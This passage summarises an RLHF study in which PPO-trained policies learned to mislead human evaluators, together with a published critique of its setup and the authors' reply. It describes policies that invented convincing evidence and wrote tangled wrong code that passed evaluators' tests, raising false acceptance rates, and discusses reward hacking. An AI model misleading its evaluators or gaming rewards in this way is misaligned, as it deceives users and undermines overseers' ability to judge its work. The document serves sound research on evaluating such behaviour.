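The experiments used two tasks. In QuALITY, a Llama-2-7B policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One QuALITY reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In APPS, a DeepSeek-Coder-7B policy wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to approximate how the evaluators checked programs, since they tended to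 write only a few simple tests.

People then judged the policies' answers without knowing which policy had written them. They had three minutes and the full passage for each QuALITY answer, and ten minutes for each program. Correctness barely changed after PPO, but people accepted more of the answers. The false positive rate below is how often people accepted a wrong answer, measured on questions that both policies got wrong.

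| Setting | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After PPO, the QuALITY policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Wrong programs written after PPO had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO than on those written before (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain their misjudgments.

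As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards, so PPO alone doesn't cause the higher acceptance rate.

### The dispute over the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead but argue that this experiment made that incentive unrealistically strong. They examined the code and found two problems with the QuALITY setup. During PPO, neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check whether an argument was true. The policy received only a short opening section of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of examples.

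When a policy can't find the correct answer and the reward model can't check it, PPO can improve little except how the policy's answers sound. When the critics reran the original code, PPO policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The SFT model from which those policies were trained already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

The researchers then reran the general reward model setting with Llama 3.1, full passages for both models, and reasoning before the answer. The score the policy was trained on rose again, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. When they again omitted or shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

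ICLR Blogposts attributes the reward hacking in the original code entirely to the missing information, but the critics' run without the passages showed no reward hacking by their own definition (score up, accuracy down). The new model or the new prompting must have stopped the small fall in accuracy, and the passages explain the large gain. If reward hacking also includes a rising score with flat accuracy, the run without passages still shows it.

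The original team replied that they left out the passage deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time they have. They also said that truncation is common in RL software and among developers with limited computing power, and that intentionality is a matter of degree. The critics answered that judges in the earlier work cited as a precedent had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper never disclosed these choices. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have worked out the setup.

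Evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted more wrong answers after PPO, so a policy trained against a poorly informed reward model can mislead better-informed people. This result matters even though the critics are right that the pipeline was unusual. The reward model had less information than the people it stood in for, and few developers would knowingly train a policy on questions it can't answer.

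The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human judges, so it did not measure the central quantity, which is how convincing the policy's wrong answers are to people. A policy that is right 72% of the time misleads people less often overall, but its remaining wrong answers could be more convincing than before. Nobody has rerun the programming experiment. The critics found that about a third of its problem descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code.

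None of this evidence concerns the preference loss. The programming task had no reward model at all, and in QuALITY the problem was the inputs. If two arguments sound equally good and only the passage shows which is true, a reward model without the passage can't tell which is true, whatever loss it was trained with. Developers should first check that the reward model and the policy both still receive everything they need after truncation.

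To compare policies on persuasion, a developer needs questions with known answers and judges who don't know them. The judges should work under a realistic time limit and see answers from both policies in random order. The developer should report the false positive rate on questions that both policies got wrong, because overall approval also rises when a policy becomes more accurate. With 200 such questions and a rate near 50%, the standard error for each policy is about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a 20-point rise but not a 5-point one.
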